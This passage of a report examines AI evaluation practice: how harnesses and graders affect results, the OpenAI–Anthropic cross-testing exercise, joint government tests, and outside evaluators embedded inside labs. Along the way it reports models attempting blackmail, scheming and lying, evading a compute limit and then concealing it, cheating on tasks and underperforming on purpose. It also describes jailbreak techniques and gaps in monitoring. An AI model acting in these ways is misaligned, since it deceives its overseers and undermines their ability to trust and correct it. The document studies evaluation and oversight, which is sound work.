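| A model has a certain ability | The strongest credible setup, including the tools and budget a capable user would have |
| One model outperforms another | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with a shared harness or a fixed set of standard ones |
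| Safeguards withstand misuse | The strongest credible attack for the kind of attacker in question |

The token limit can affect scores as much as the harness does. OpenAI cites an AISI test on simulated computer networks in which raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Scores were still rising at 100 million tokens, so the result was a lower bound on the model's ability. When the token limit is fixed, a harness that wastes tokens could make a dangerous model look safe.

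OpenAI also wants evaluators to check for cheating, refusals, broken tasks, deliberate underperformance and test answers that the model has already seen. These checks can change a result substantially. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours, then cut it to about 6 hours after people reviewed the runs and excluded successes that came from cheating.

OpenAI asks outside evaluators of its models to include a baseline run in Codex, which it calls a "common floor". This is reasonable because customers use Codex, but METR found that GPT-5 did no better in it, so evaluators should not assume that Codex brings out a model's full ability. OpenAI also suggests that Codex could serve as the shared harness for comparing different companies' models. Codex is open source, but OpenAI would still choose its defaults. The playbook does not specify how to test for misaligned conduct,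 the area where the choice of harness has been studied least.

Another proposal is for an outside auditor to run each test twice, once with the company's own tooling and once in a standard setup, and publish both scores. Suppose Northmere's agent solves 70% of tasks in its own harness and 62% in the standard one, while Calder's solves 66% and 64%. Northmere leads by 4 points when each agent uses its own harness, but Calder leads by 2 in the standard one. Publishing only one pair of scores would hide that the ranking depends on the setup.

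Both leads could also be due to chance. Liu and Han calculate that a comparison of two harnesses on 445 tasks will reliably detect a difference of about 5 points. The 8-point gap between Northmere's two scores would probably be real, but an evaluator would need more runs to tell which lab was ahead. The extra runs make the proposal time-consuming, which is a particular problem for an evaluator with only three weeks.

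Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* uses a simple harness by default and includes some results from Claude Code and Codex. The default harness has one editing tool in Anthropic's style and another in OpenAI's, because those companies have the two leading interfaces for coding models. Other developers often adopt the same tools, but a standard setup can still suit some labs' models better than others'.

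### From tools to the people who use them

These experiments suggest that an evaluator who knows only one good harness may be able to use it at other labs without much effect on the scores, at least for programming tasks. None of them held the model and harness fixed while changing the evaluator, so they can't show whether she would notice if the harness was failing.

Setting up a harness badly can affect scores far more than choosing the wrong one. Liu and Han cite a study in which the same harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the test and 73.4% with a complete one. This 54-point gap is larger than any difference between harnesses in their own experiments. An evaluator with little experience of a harness might report the lower figure as the model's ability.

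Good evaluators catch such problems by looking into surprising results. METR read transcripts of tasks on which the labs' harnesses had done much worse than its own, and found that its scoring code had rejected some correct answers because of stray spaces or line breaks. Kapoor and colleagues found from their logs that one published harness contained examples from the test, and threw out the results, having already paid for the runs. Evaluators can use this kind of careful reading at any lab, but one with only a single harness would lack the second set of results that showed METR where to look.

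## What happened when institutions tested models together or tested each other's

Since 2024, several institutions have had different teams test the same models, each with its own methods. In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each used their in-house safety tests and graders to evaluate the other's public models. Of these exercises, this one came closest to directly testing whether evaluators can apply their own lab's tools to another lab's models.

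### What each lab tested

OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The last two are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and OpenAI usually ran the Claude models the same way. OpenAI and Anthropic both relaxed some external safeguards that would have blocked the tests. OpenAI used Claude's public interface and changed its tests as little as possible. It did not attempt an exact comparison, because differences in access and "deep familiarity with our own models" would have made a fair one difficult.

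The labs published their reports in August 2025. OpenAI had already released GPT-5 by then, and all the models are now long out of date, so the scores are history. OpenAI's tests fell into four families:

| Family | What OpenAI tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction hierarchy | Whether a model keeps to its background instructions when a user tries to override them | Claude did as well as o3 or slightly better; both Claude models and o3 protected a hidden password every time |
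| Jailbreaking | Whether a model's training holds up against trick prompts | Claude scored a little below o3 and o4-mini; GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did clearly worse |
| Hallucination | Whether a model invents facts when it can't look them up | Claude declined up to 70% of questions; o3 answered far more, with more errors |
| Scheming | Whether an agent under pressure breaks rules or lies about it | o3 and Sonnet 4 did best, Opus 4 and o4-mini worse |

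Anthropic used a different kind of test, according to an unofficial summary of its report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. Agents built on Claude held thousands of simulated conversations with the models and looked for bad behaviour. An investigator agent also ran 50 audits of each model, each about 100 turns long. Anthropic's researchers added hand-built scenarios in which a model could blackmail someone or leak documents.

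They judged o3 better aligned than Claude Opus 4 on most measures. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than the Claude models to help with simulated misuse, such as making drugs or planning attacks. Every model would attempt blackmail if it had a clear opportunity and a strong enough motive.

### How the two labs rated the same models

The labs largely agreed about o3 and Opus 4. OpenAI found less scheming in o3, and Anthropic rated o3 above its own model on most of its measures. OpenAI in turn rated Claude best at keeping to its instructions when a user pushed against them. Neither result looks like favouritism, although both labs had a reason to be polite because each was about to be the subject of the other's report.

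OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about o4-mini. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests it was nearly as robust as o3, but Anthropic grouped it with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as a model that often helped with misuse after little persuasion. Both labs could be right, because they tested it differently. OpenAI's main jailbreak test disguised forbidden requests, for example by translating them or asking how people had done such things in the past. Anthropic's agents often asked directly, sometimes after giving the model permissive background instructions. An evaluator who used only OpenAI's jailbreak tests on o4-mini could have missed the problem, even if she knew the model well.

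Their figures on refusals also seem to conflict, because the two labs measured different things. OpenAI asked for obscure facts, where declining may be the honest response, and found that Claude declined far more often than OpenAI's own models. Anthropic measured inappropriate refusals in extreme, artificial situations and found that o3 had the highest rate, at about 4%, against less than 1% for Sonnet 4.

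OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic found mostly matched problems it was already working on. It said some of the scenarios, such as those on whistleblowing and spirituality, went beyond what it usually tested. A company has an obvious motive to say it already knew about its weaknesses. But if OpenAI's account is right, people from another lab needed only a couple of months to find much of what its own staff knew about them, which is encouraging evidence for portability.

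### How unfamiliarity distorted the scores

In its main jailbreak test, OpenAI gave each model 60 forbidden questions, each disguised in roughly 20 ways, for about 1,200 prompts in all. A grading model then scored how harmful each reply was. When OpenAI's staff read a large selection of the apparent failures, they concluded that grader errors explained most of the gap between Claude and the two OpenAI reasoning models.

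The grader made mistakes about every model, but more about Claude. It tended to go wrong when a model steered a request toward something harmless without bluntly refusing it. In one test, a landlord wanted a polite way to turn away families, old people and people with disabilities. The grader passed Sonnet 4, which refused, but failed Opus 4, which listed lawful criteria, such as income and rental history, and told the landlord to apply them to everyone.

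OpenAI's scoring method can magnify such mistakes because it counts only the most harmful tenth of attempts. Suppose a model answers all 1,200 prompts safely, but the grader marks 24 replies as completely harmful. The average score would be 98% over all replies, but 80% over the worst 120, which include all 24 mistakes. An evaluator who moves to another lab should therefore check her grading model by hand on the new lab's transcripts, even if it worked well at the old one.

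Reading the transcripts also corrected a result that was too favorable to Claude. Both Claude models resisted some harmful requests that OpenAI had translated into less common languages, but apparently only because they didn't understand the requests.

Other mismatches pushed the results in different directions:

| Mismatch | Testing lab | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Testers had found the attacks by probing OpenAI's models | OpenAI | Claude looks safer than it is |
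| The grader misread tactful refusals | OpenAI | Claude looks less safe |
| OpenAI left out a layer of instructions that Claude lacked | OpenAI | OpenAI's models look less safe than they are in real products |
| Anthropic's text-based harnesses did not suit OpenAI's interface | Anthropic | OpenAI's reasoning models look less capable, even at sabotage |
| Outsiders could not write the start of an OpenAI model's reply | Anthropic | Some attacks don't work, so weaknesses may go unnoticed |

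The missing layer of instructions, the developer message, made a large difference in one test. OpenAI told each model to act as a maths tutor and guide students without giving away answers, then tried to persuade it to break those instructions. With a developer message, o3 scored above 98% and GPT-4.1 above 75%. OpenAI left those results out of the main comparison because Claude had no equivalent. That made the comparison fairer but understated how well OpenAI's models would do for a customer who used developer messages.

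The scheming tests are harder to interpret. OpenAI and Apollo Research had built almost all of the 13 scenarios by looking for situations in which OpenAI's smaller reasoning models schemed, so Claude should have had an advantage. Yet OpenAI found almost no difference between its own models and Claude. The scenarios may work equally well on any lab's models, or Claude may have been more prone to scheme in ways these scenarios were not designed to detect.

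OpenAI's testers also had to get used to how Claude writes. When o3 planned to lie, its reasoning was usually explicit about it, whereas Opus 4's often avoided any word connected with lying. In one scenario, Opus 4 had used a loophole to get around a computing limit. When asked about it, the model planned an explanation that stressed technical details and admitted nothing. An evaluator who had learned on o3 to look for open talk of deception could have missed this. OpenAI's staff noticed it, so careful reading made up for at least some of their inexperience with Claude, though nobody knows what they missed.

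### Plans for a second round

The two labs do not appear to have published another round. Anthropic's index of its alignment research lists only the 2025 exercise in its entries up to July 2026, though the company has kept testing other developers' models on its own. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported that the two labs had come close to a new agreement. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) relays a podcast's account that the plan reached the contract stage before the labs abandoned it for unknown reasons.

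Ehsan suggests some obstacles. A rival with access could use a model's answers to train a cheaper imitation, and would learn where the model's safeguards fail. If the rival warned of a danger and the lab released the model anyway, the warning could become evidence in a lawsuit. These are guesses about why the deal failed. Still, other leading labs have some of the most skilled evaluators, and a lab has more reason to keep them away from an unreleased model than any other outsiders.

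### Three government teams, one model

Government institutes, which don't compete with the labs, have run joint tests through an international network of AI safety institutes. The first took place in October and November 2024. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes how teams from Singapore, Britain and the United States tested Llama 3.1 405B. Meta had released the model for anyone to download, so no team had privileged access, which removes one of the main complications in the OpenAI and Anthropic exercise.

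One test consisted of school maths problems. All three teams gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the Singaporean and American teams even used the same examples. Yet the model scored 89.9% in Singapore's test and 96.4% in the Americans', a gap that a team working alone would not have seen. The teams then shared their code and read the transcripts together. They traced the differences to the limits on the length of replies and to how the software picked the final answer out of each reply. After the correction, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, so about six in ten of the model's apparent mistakes had come from the test setup.

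On a reading test that included unanswerable questions, the teams differed by choice. The score here combines how many of the right words an answer contains with how few wrong ones:

| Team | Setup | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Basic instructions, no examples | 73.3 |
| Singapore | Basic instructions, four examples | 77.5 |
| United States | Detailed instructions tuned for the test, step-by-step reasoning, no examples | 82.7 |

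None of these scores is wrong. The American figure is the best guide to what the model could do with some effort, and the British one is closer to what a casual user would get. But the teams changed several things at once, so nobody can tell how much the reasoning and the tuned instructions each added.

The network also ran the model on two platforms, AISI's Inspect and a Singaporean toolkit called Moonshot, as a step towards making such tools work together. It published the scores by country, not by platform, so readers can't tell whether the choice of platform mattered. The settings behind the maths discrepancy exist in any such tool, so an evaluator who knows to check them could probably find the same fault in unfamiliar software, although she would need longer to locate the right line of code.

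### From languages to agents

The American team also tested the model in 14 languages. It did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the team had written its examples of step-by-step reasoning only in English, which may have lowered the model's scores in the other languages. The network's members concluded that native speakers should help design such tests.

The second exercise examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, with participants from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) from Australia's Department of Industry. Experience with a particular lab helps little with this kind of testing. Someone who can't read Swahili can't tell whether a grading model has understood a Swahili transcript,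 whichever company made the model under test.

The third exercise, in July 2025, moved on to agents. The same three countries led it and the same others took part, according to Australia's Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The tests covered fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity, and the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity part, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* says the aim was to align the participants' approaches to testing agents. Agreeing on a method mattered more than scores for particular models. Agents leave more room for disagreement than maths problems do, because testers have to choose the tools, the budget and the number of attempts, and decide whether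 an agent that fails halfway through a fraud has behaved safely.

An earlier joint test gives a better idea of how much such choices can matter. *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, published by the American standards agency NIST, describes how the British and American institutes tested o1, OpenAI's first full reasoning model, before its release in December 2024. The version they received had trouble using tools and formatting its output. Both institutes noticed this and, in limited time, adapted their harnesses to the unfamiliar model, partly by rewording prompts and adding simple ways for the agent to recover from errors. They warned that a version better suited to tools might still score higher, but they couldn't tell how much ability remained hidden.

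The American and British teams got opposite results on hacking. On the Americans' 40 public challenges, o1 solved 45% and the best comparison model solved 35%. On the British institute's apprentice-level challenges, o1 solved 36% and the best comparison model solved 46%. On the American challenges, o1 led by only four, which could be due to chance. Most of the British challenges were private, so models were less likely to have seen them in training. Because the teams used different tasks, the results can't show whether either team was better at getting o1 to perform.

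### Agreement without an answer key

Comparing scores exposed the Singaporean team's error because the other teams had not made the same one. If all three had used the same faulty software, they would have agreed on the wrong number. Weekly meetings and shared code help teams correct mistakes, but they also make agreement weaker evidence that the teams are right. Although each maths problem had a known answer, nobody knew the model's true score. The true number of faults in Claude and o3 was also unknown, so nobody can calculate what share of them either lab missed.

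The OpenAI and Anthropic exercise came close to a design that could have measured the effect of unfamiliarity, since each lab's report covered models from both companies. Suppose that Northmere and Calder did the same, but looked for 100 faults that a third party had planted in each lab's model:

| Team | Faults found in Northmere's model | Faults found in Calder's model |
|---|---|---|
| Northmere's evaluators | 80 | 65 |
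| Calder's evaluators | 70 | 75 |

The home team finds 10 more faults than the visitors at both labs. Northmere's evaluators find 15 fewer faults in Calder's model than in Northmere's, and the second team's results suggest that 5 of those 15 arose because Calder's faults were harder to find. Without the second team, the whole drop could be mistaken for an effect of unfamiliarity. This calculation isn't possible for OpenAI and Anthropic, because they ran different tests and had no planted faults to count.

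Even then, the 10 would reflect both the home team's knowledge and any extra access it had. To isolate the effect of training, the organisers would have to give equal access to evaluators who had used only one lab's tools and evaluators who had used several. None of the exercises did this. They relied on specialist teams whose members could consult one another, so the teams' success with unfamiliar models is a poor guide to how an evaluator with experience of a single lab would do alone.

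AuditBench is a set of 56 language models in which Anthropic researchers planted hidden behaviours. Evaluators from several labs could search the same models for those behaviours without any lab having to give a rival access to an unreleased product.

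## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Labs have good commercial reasons to keep a rival's staff away from an unreleased model. Nonprofits and consultants are less of a commercial threat, and in the autumn of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began offering some of them desks, laptops and access to internal systems. An evaluator working inside a lab can learn far more about it than she could from outside, but she depends on the lab for nearly everything she works with.

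### Who evaluates whom

Most published tests of leading models still come from the companies that built them. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, traces every evaluation in 75 system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's abilities and risks. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were the developer's own.

The same few outside evaluators appear in several developers' system cards. This is mild evidence that their skills carry over, although a developer might also be happy to cite a test that found nothing because it didn't work on its model. This overlap also means that one evaluator's mistake can affect several labs' safety claims. The evaluators' funding comes from a small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and is more concentrated than chance would produce. Some evaluators take funding from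 developers they help to evaluate. The 68% figure is only a rough guide to who has influence, because it counts a short quiz and a month-long investigation as one evaluation each.

An evaluator can be named in a system card without having controlled the test. Adan and colleagues distinguish authority over an evaluation's design from authority over its infrastructure. An evaluator has design authority if it decides what counts as harm and how to score it, and has less if it writes tasks under another institution's rules. Infrastructure authority means control of the computers, data, money and model access. Adan and colleagues credit an evaluator with this authority only if the provider can't withdraw these resources at will, so a philanthropic grant counts in full and free credits from an AI company count in part.

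They applied the distinction to twelve African evaluation projects and to the ten institutes in the international network's three joint tests. African teams that designed an evaluation but did not control its infrastructure reached partial independence at most. In the joint tests, the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute moved from annotating data to building tasks about fraud and phishing, but there is no record that it ran a model.

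A dozen projects is a small sample, and part of the result follows from the definitions. Adan and colleagues ask whether an evaluator can keep working without risk to her infrastructure, so a team whose provider can cut it off will almost always fail that test. The distinction is still useful for embedded evaluators, whom they did not study. Ines may choose what to investigate at Northmere, but Northmere owns the laptop, the logs and the model. No arrangement can fully change that, since a lab's logs have to stay on its own servers. Her independence therefore depends heavily on what the agreement lets Northmere refuse, take back or delete.

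### What the labs promised and what they agreed

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that committed the company to "ongoing, employee-like access" for a team of outside evaluators. They would check that Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September that his company would do the same.

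Anthropic has since made two very different arrangements. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR, which takes no payment from Anthropic, had started to receive employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six-member METR team uses Anthropic's equipment and offices and has roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

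The other arrangement is with Accenture, a large consulting firm. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will test models and their safeguards, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic is paying for the evaluation. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic also said that pooled or government funding would be better.

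By DeAngelo's reasoning, Accenture should be hard to sway, because it could lose a lot of other business if clients stopped trusting it. But as with the accounting firms' local offices, the Faculty team inside Anthropic may depend on Anthropic much more than Accenture as a whole does. The investment could also affect how evaluators learn their work. Anthropic's share averages $200 million a year, whereas METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. If Accenture trains hundreds of new evaluators mainly on Anthropic's systems, it could create the largest group of evaluators who know only one lab's tooling. It could avoid this by sending them to other labs early in their careers.

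OpenAI named four organisations in November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table sets the two pilots with the most detailed terms beside METR's work at Anthropic:

| Evaluator | People and time | Subject | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with ongoing access | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | METR publishes its findings; Anthropic has no veto but can require some redactions |
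| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models work against their developer's control, and whether anyone would notice | Two public reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, starting in early December | How well OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | One public report, covering released models only |

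METR will also work at OpenAI, where it will first look for misconduct in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments within the agreed access.

The fourth organisation, Goodfire, studies the internal workings of models, and its main audience will be OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also relays a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a company hoping for a better offer might be tempted to judge the potential buyer leniently, as credit analysts did with companies that later hired them.

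### How close the access comes to an employee's

OpenAI's pilots give evaluators much less than Altman promised. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce's staff can read the raw reasoning of a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can also read selected internal tests and many old transcripts. They can ask for more during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether they get it.

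Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to OpenAI employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an OpenAI employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before having a substantive conversation. Anthropic, by contrast, encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks.

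An approved list makes it harder for evaluators to learn things nobody thought to ask about. Suppose an engineer at Northmere knows that the monitoring system silently skips very long transcripts. She might mention this to an evaluator over lunch, but she is less likely to if the evaluator must first tell Northmere's management about the conversation. OpenAI replied to NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, that there are no standards yet for this kind of work, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

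Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This reasonably protects against misunderstandings, but it gives OpenAI a say over the most awkward kind of evidence. Apollo has secured the right to report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and to explain how that limited its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the deal.

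OpenAI must also approve each Transluce employee who comes on site, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Any company would want to check who works in its offices, but a lab could also use such a rule to keep out a known critic without giving the real reason. Transluce has promised to publish which of its access requests OpenAI refused, and it would be useful if it also published how many of its staff OpenAI refused.

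Anthropic's conflict-of-interest criteria rule out evaluators who hold equity in the company they assess, and OpenAI's protocols include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods. Cooling-off periods usually require people to wait before moving between an overseer and the company it oversees. The wait does not undo any leniency before the move, as with the credit analysts, or address existing friendships.

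### One evaluator at two labs

METR's work is the best real evidence so far on whether evaluators can work across labs, because it has done the same kind of job inside both companies. Its staff tested Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents for three weeks and reported in March. In October, they reported on an equivalent three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring. METR says it found new vulnerabilities in both tests. It also assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release in June, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

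So METR's methods still worked when it changed labs, but it is harder to say whether they worked equally well. One METR employee did the work at Anthropic, while a colleague from Redwood Research joined in at OpenAI, and by October METR had learned from its first attempt. Nobody knows how many vulnerabilities either system contained, so METR could have found 80% of them at one lab and 40% at the other and still written similar summaries.

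The results also describe METR as a whole, not individual evaluators. An organisation can work well at two labs by keeping a specialist team for each, even if neither team could do the other's job. The labs may prefer separate teams. Anthropic removed material from one of METR's reports, saying it could help other developers move faster, and would have reason to worry about anyone who read that material and then worked inside OpenAI.

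Confidentiality could therefore make an evaluator's knowledge lab-specific even when it would be useful elsewhere. Suppose Ines learns at Northmere that agents often hide failed jobs in a certain kind of log file. Checking those files might also work at Calder, but if she may not mention or act on what she learned, the contract has made her training specific in Becker's sense. A sensible agreement would let her take general lessons about how to search to other labs and keep only the company's technical details secret. Publishing descriptions of test methods would also help, since she could then use them anywhere.

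METR's access also differs between the labs. Its team at Anthropic can explore widely, but at OpenAI METR will start with one training run. As in Lazear's model, skill with internal tools will probably matter less at OpenAI, and skill in experimental design will matter more. If METR finds fewer problems at OpenAI in 2027, the narrower access will be at least as likely a reason as its staff's inexperience.

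Apollo, by comparison, has worked more closely with OpenAI in the past. The two have jointly tested training meant to prevent scheming and studied how models behave when they know they are being watched. Those projects should help Apollo's team settle in quickly. Apollo will also have four months to learn, compared with Transluce's six weeks. Transluce partly makes up for this by examining one fairly narrow subject and bringing some of its own tools. Transluce and OpenAI also plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027. If the same people return, they will start with what they learned in the pilot.

 

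Outsiders will find it hard to check the work of evaluators embedded in a lab, however skilled those evaluators are. Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer of the AI company Hugging Face, said at a conference in October that reproducing a test may require the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. She also warned that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare, EconoTimes reported.

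### One lab's yardstick

METR's largest embedded project so far shows how much a result can depend on a lab's own measuring tools. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. That is about 28 person-weeks of work, compared with three for the monitoring test in March. The staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

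METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any change was due to AI doing the research. It relied heavily on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. On that index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as in the previous period, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4.

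At the first rate, Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it would previously have made in nearly two, and at the second, as much as it would have made in less than a year and a half. METR offered two explanations for the gap. The wider data may understate Anthropic's recent gains because its models are less tuned to standard tests than other companies' models, or Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low. An evaluator who had used only Anthropic's index would not have seen the gap. METR settled on roughly double the old rate, but said it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate.

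### Who can change a report

METR worked under several sets of publication rules at Anthropic within about two months:

| Published in 2026 | Subject | Anthropic's rights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Claude Mythos 5.1's research ability | Review and edit METR's summary | METR approved the final text |
| 20 October | Misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report | Veto the review or redact any part | No redactions; METR made minor changes but kept its conclusions |
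| 5 November | Speed of Anthropic's research | Redact any non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

In a note on its independence, METR (2026) says its assessment of Mythos 5.1 drew mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 tests, and on ten working days of its own access to the model. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say they worked only from Anthropic's internal report and expected better terms in future.

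A veto can mislead readers even if the lab seldom uses it. Suppose evaluators write 60 favourable reviews and 40 critical ones, and labs block half of the critical ones. Then 75% of the published reviews are favourable, compared with 60% of those written, even if every published review is honest. An evaluator may also soften a draft because she knows the lab could block it, and readers could not tell this from a statement that the lab made no redactions.

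In October, Anthropic gave up its veto for METR's embedded work. It can still require redactions, and it decides what qualifies, but only within narrow categories it set in advance. These include customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built, as Dmytro Syzov (2026) reported for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. The November assessment came out after Anthropic announced this change but under a broader right to redact anything non-public, so it does not test the new terms. METR's next few reports should show whether the narrower categories make a difference.

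OpenAI's agreement with Transluce has a different restriction. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. If it finds a serious problem in one, the full account will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees the company. That is much better than reporting only to the team under review. Still, internal models may be more capable than released ones, and the public would learn nothing from Transluce about the models that matter most for risks inside the company.

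*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. A delay makes sense for a security hole that an attacker could use, but it is harder to justify for a finding that a company broke its own commitments, because nobody can exploit that finding and the delay mostly benefits the company.

### Whether METR is too close to Anthropic

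Four days after Altman's promise, the newsletter writer SE Gyges argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR is not independent enough and has too few staff, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to step aside under the rules for financial auditors, which treat living with or dating a client's employees as a conflict of interest.

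METR's published reviews are the best evidence on whether those ties make METR lenient. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It found the company's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small survey of its own staff and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it based that judgment partly on its own tests and on the lack of any public sign that the model could automate research.

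METR then published an updated review to cover Anthropic's planned corrections, but it kept the original online and recommended reading the original instead. Anthropic did not cut off METR's access, and within months METR had much more access than before. Both facts count against the simplest version of the charge, that harsh evaluators lose access or that criticism disappears after the company objects.

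The November reviews are a harder test, because the subject was more sensitive. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said that a figure above 2 was plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

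Anthropic's public sentence was literally consistent with 1.97. But the difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate, and readers could easily have imagined a figure like 1.3. The wording mattered because a doubling was close to a warning level in the company's safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

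Only someone with access to the private report could have found the discrepancy, and an evaluator captured by the company would have had little reason to publish it. This is good evidence that METR can both discover an unwelcome fact about Anthropic and report it, the two parts of DeAngelo's definition. It doesn't show how often METR does so, because readers can't see any criticisms that METR persuaded itself to drop.

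The redactions also weaken the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the staff list what they could and could not discuss. They say they could share their main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic's explanation, that the material could speed up other developers, is believable for a report about how to do AI research faster. But Anthropic could give the same explanation for removing something embarrassing, and outsiders can't tell the difference.

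Suppose an evaluator bases her conclusion on ten pieces of evidence and the lab redacts the six most alarming. The remaining four will look mild, but her conclusion still reflects all ten. Readers who trust her lose little, but others have only the four remaining pieces to go on, and those may be misleading. Heavy redaction therefore makes the evaluator's reputation, and the social ties that Gyges objects to, matter more.

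According to METR, much of the hidden evidence also had several plausible readings, and both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. Friendship and shared assumptions have the most influence when evidence is this ambiguous. Yet Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that the assessment had led many people to expect AI to start improving itself sooner.

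A second evaluator with the same access but different personal ties would be the most direct check. Anthropic could ask Accenture or another organisation to read the same unredacted material and reach its own conclusion before seeing METR's. People who distrust METR would be reassured if the two agreed, and any disagreement would show how much the conclusions depended on judgement. OpenAI's pilots provide only a little of this comparison because each organisation studies its own subject, although Apollo and METR will both look for misconduct during training.

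Gyges's complaint about staffing is somewhat weaker now that METR has six people inside Anthropic and more money to hire others, but the complaint about authority still stands. METR can publish that a company crossed its own warning line, but it can't make the company stop, and it works inside Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners stationed inside large banks, but the law gives those examiners their access.

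Transluce accepts part of this criticism, writing that embedded assessments can't replace other forms of public transparency and oversight. It will describe its working conditions using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. A legal right of entry would answer Gyges's strongest objection if the company could not choose who used it.

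## How three older professions trained people across suppliers

American nuclear plant owners must by law let staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspect their premises. But inspectors also need to understand the reactors, and reactors from different makers work differently. Accountants faced a similar problem when their clients bought computers, and so did digital forensic examiners when a few companies came to supply many of their tools.

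### Nuclear inspectors and reactor designs

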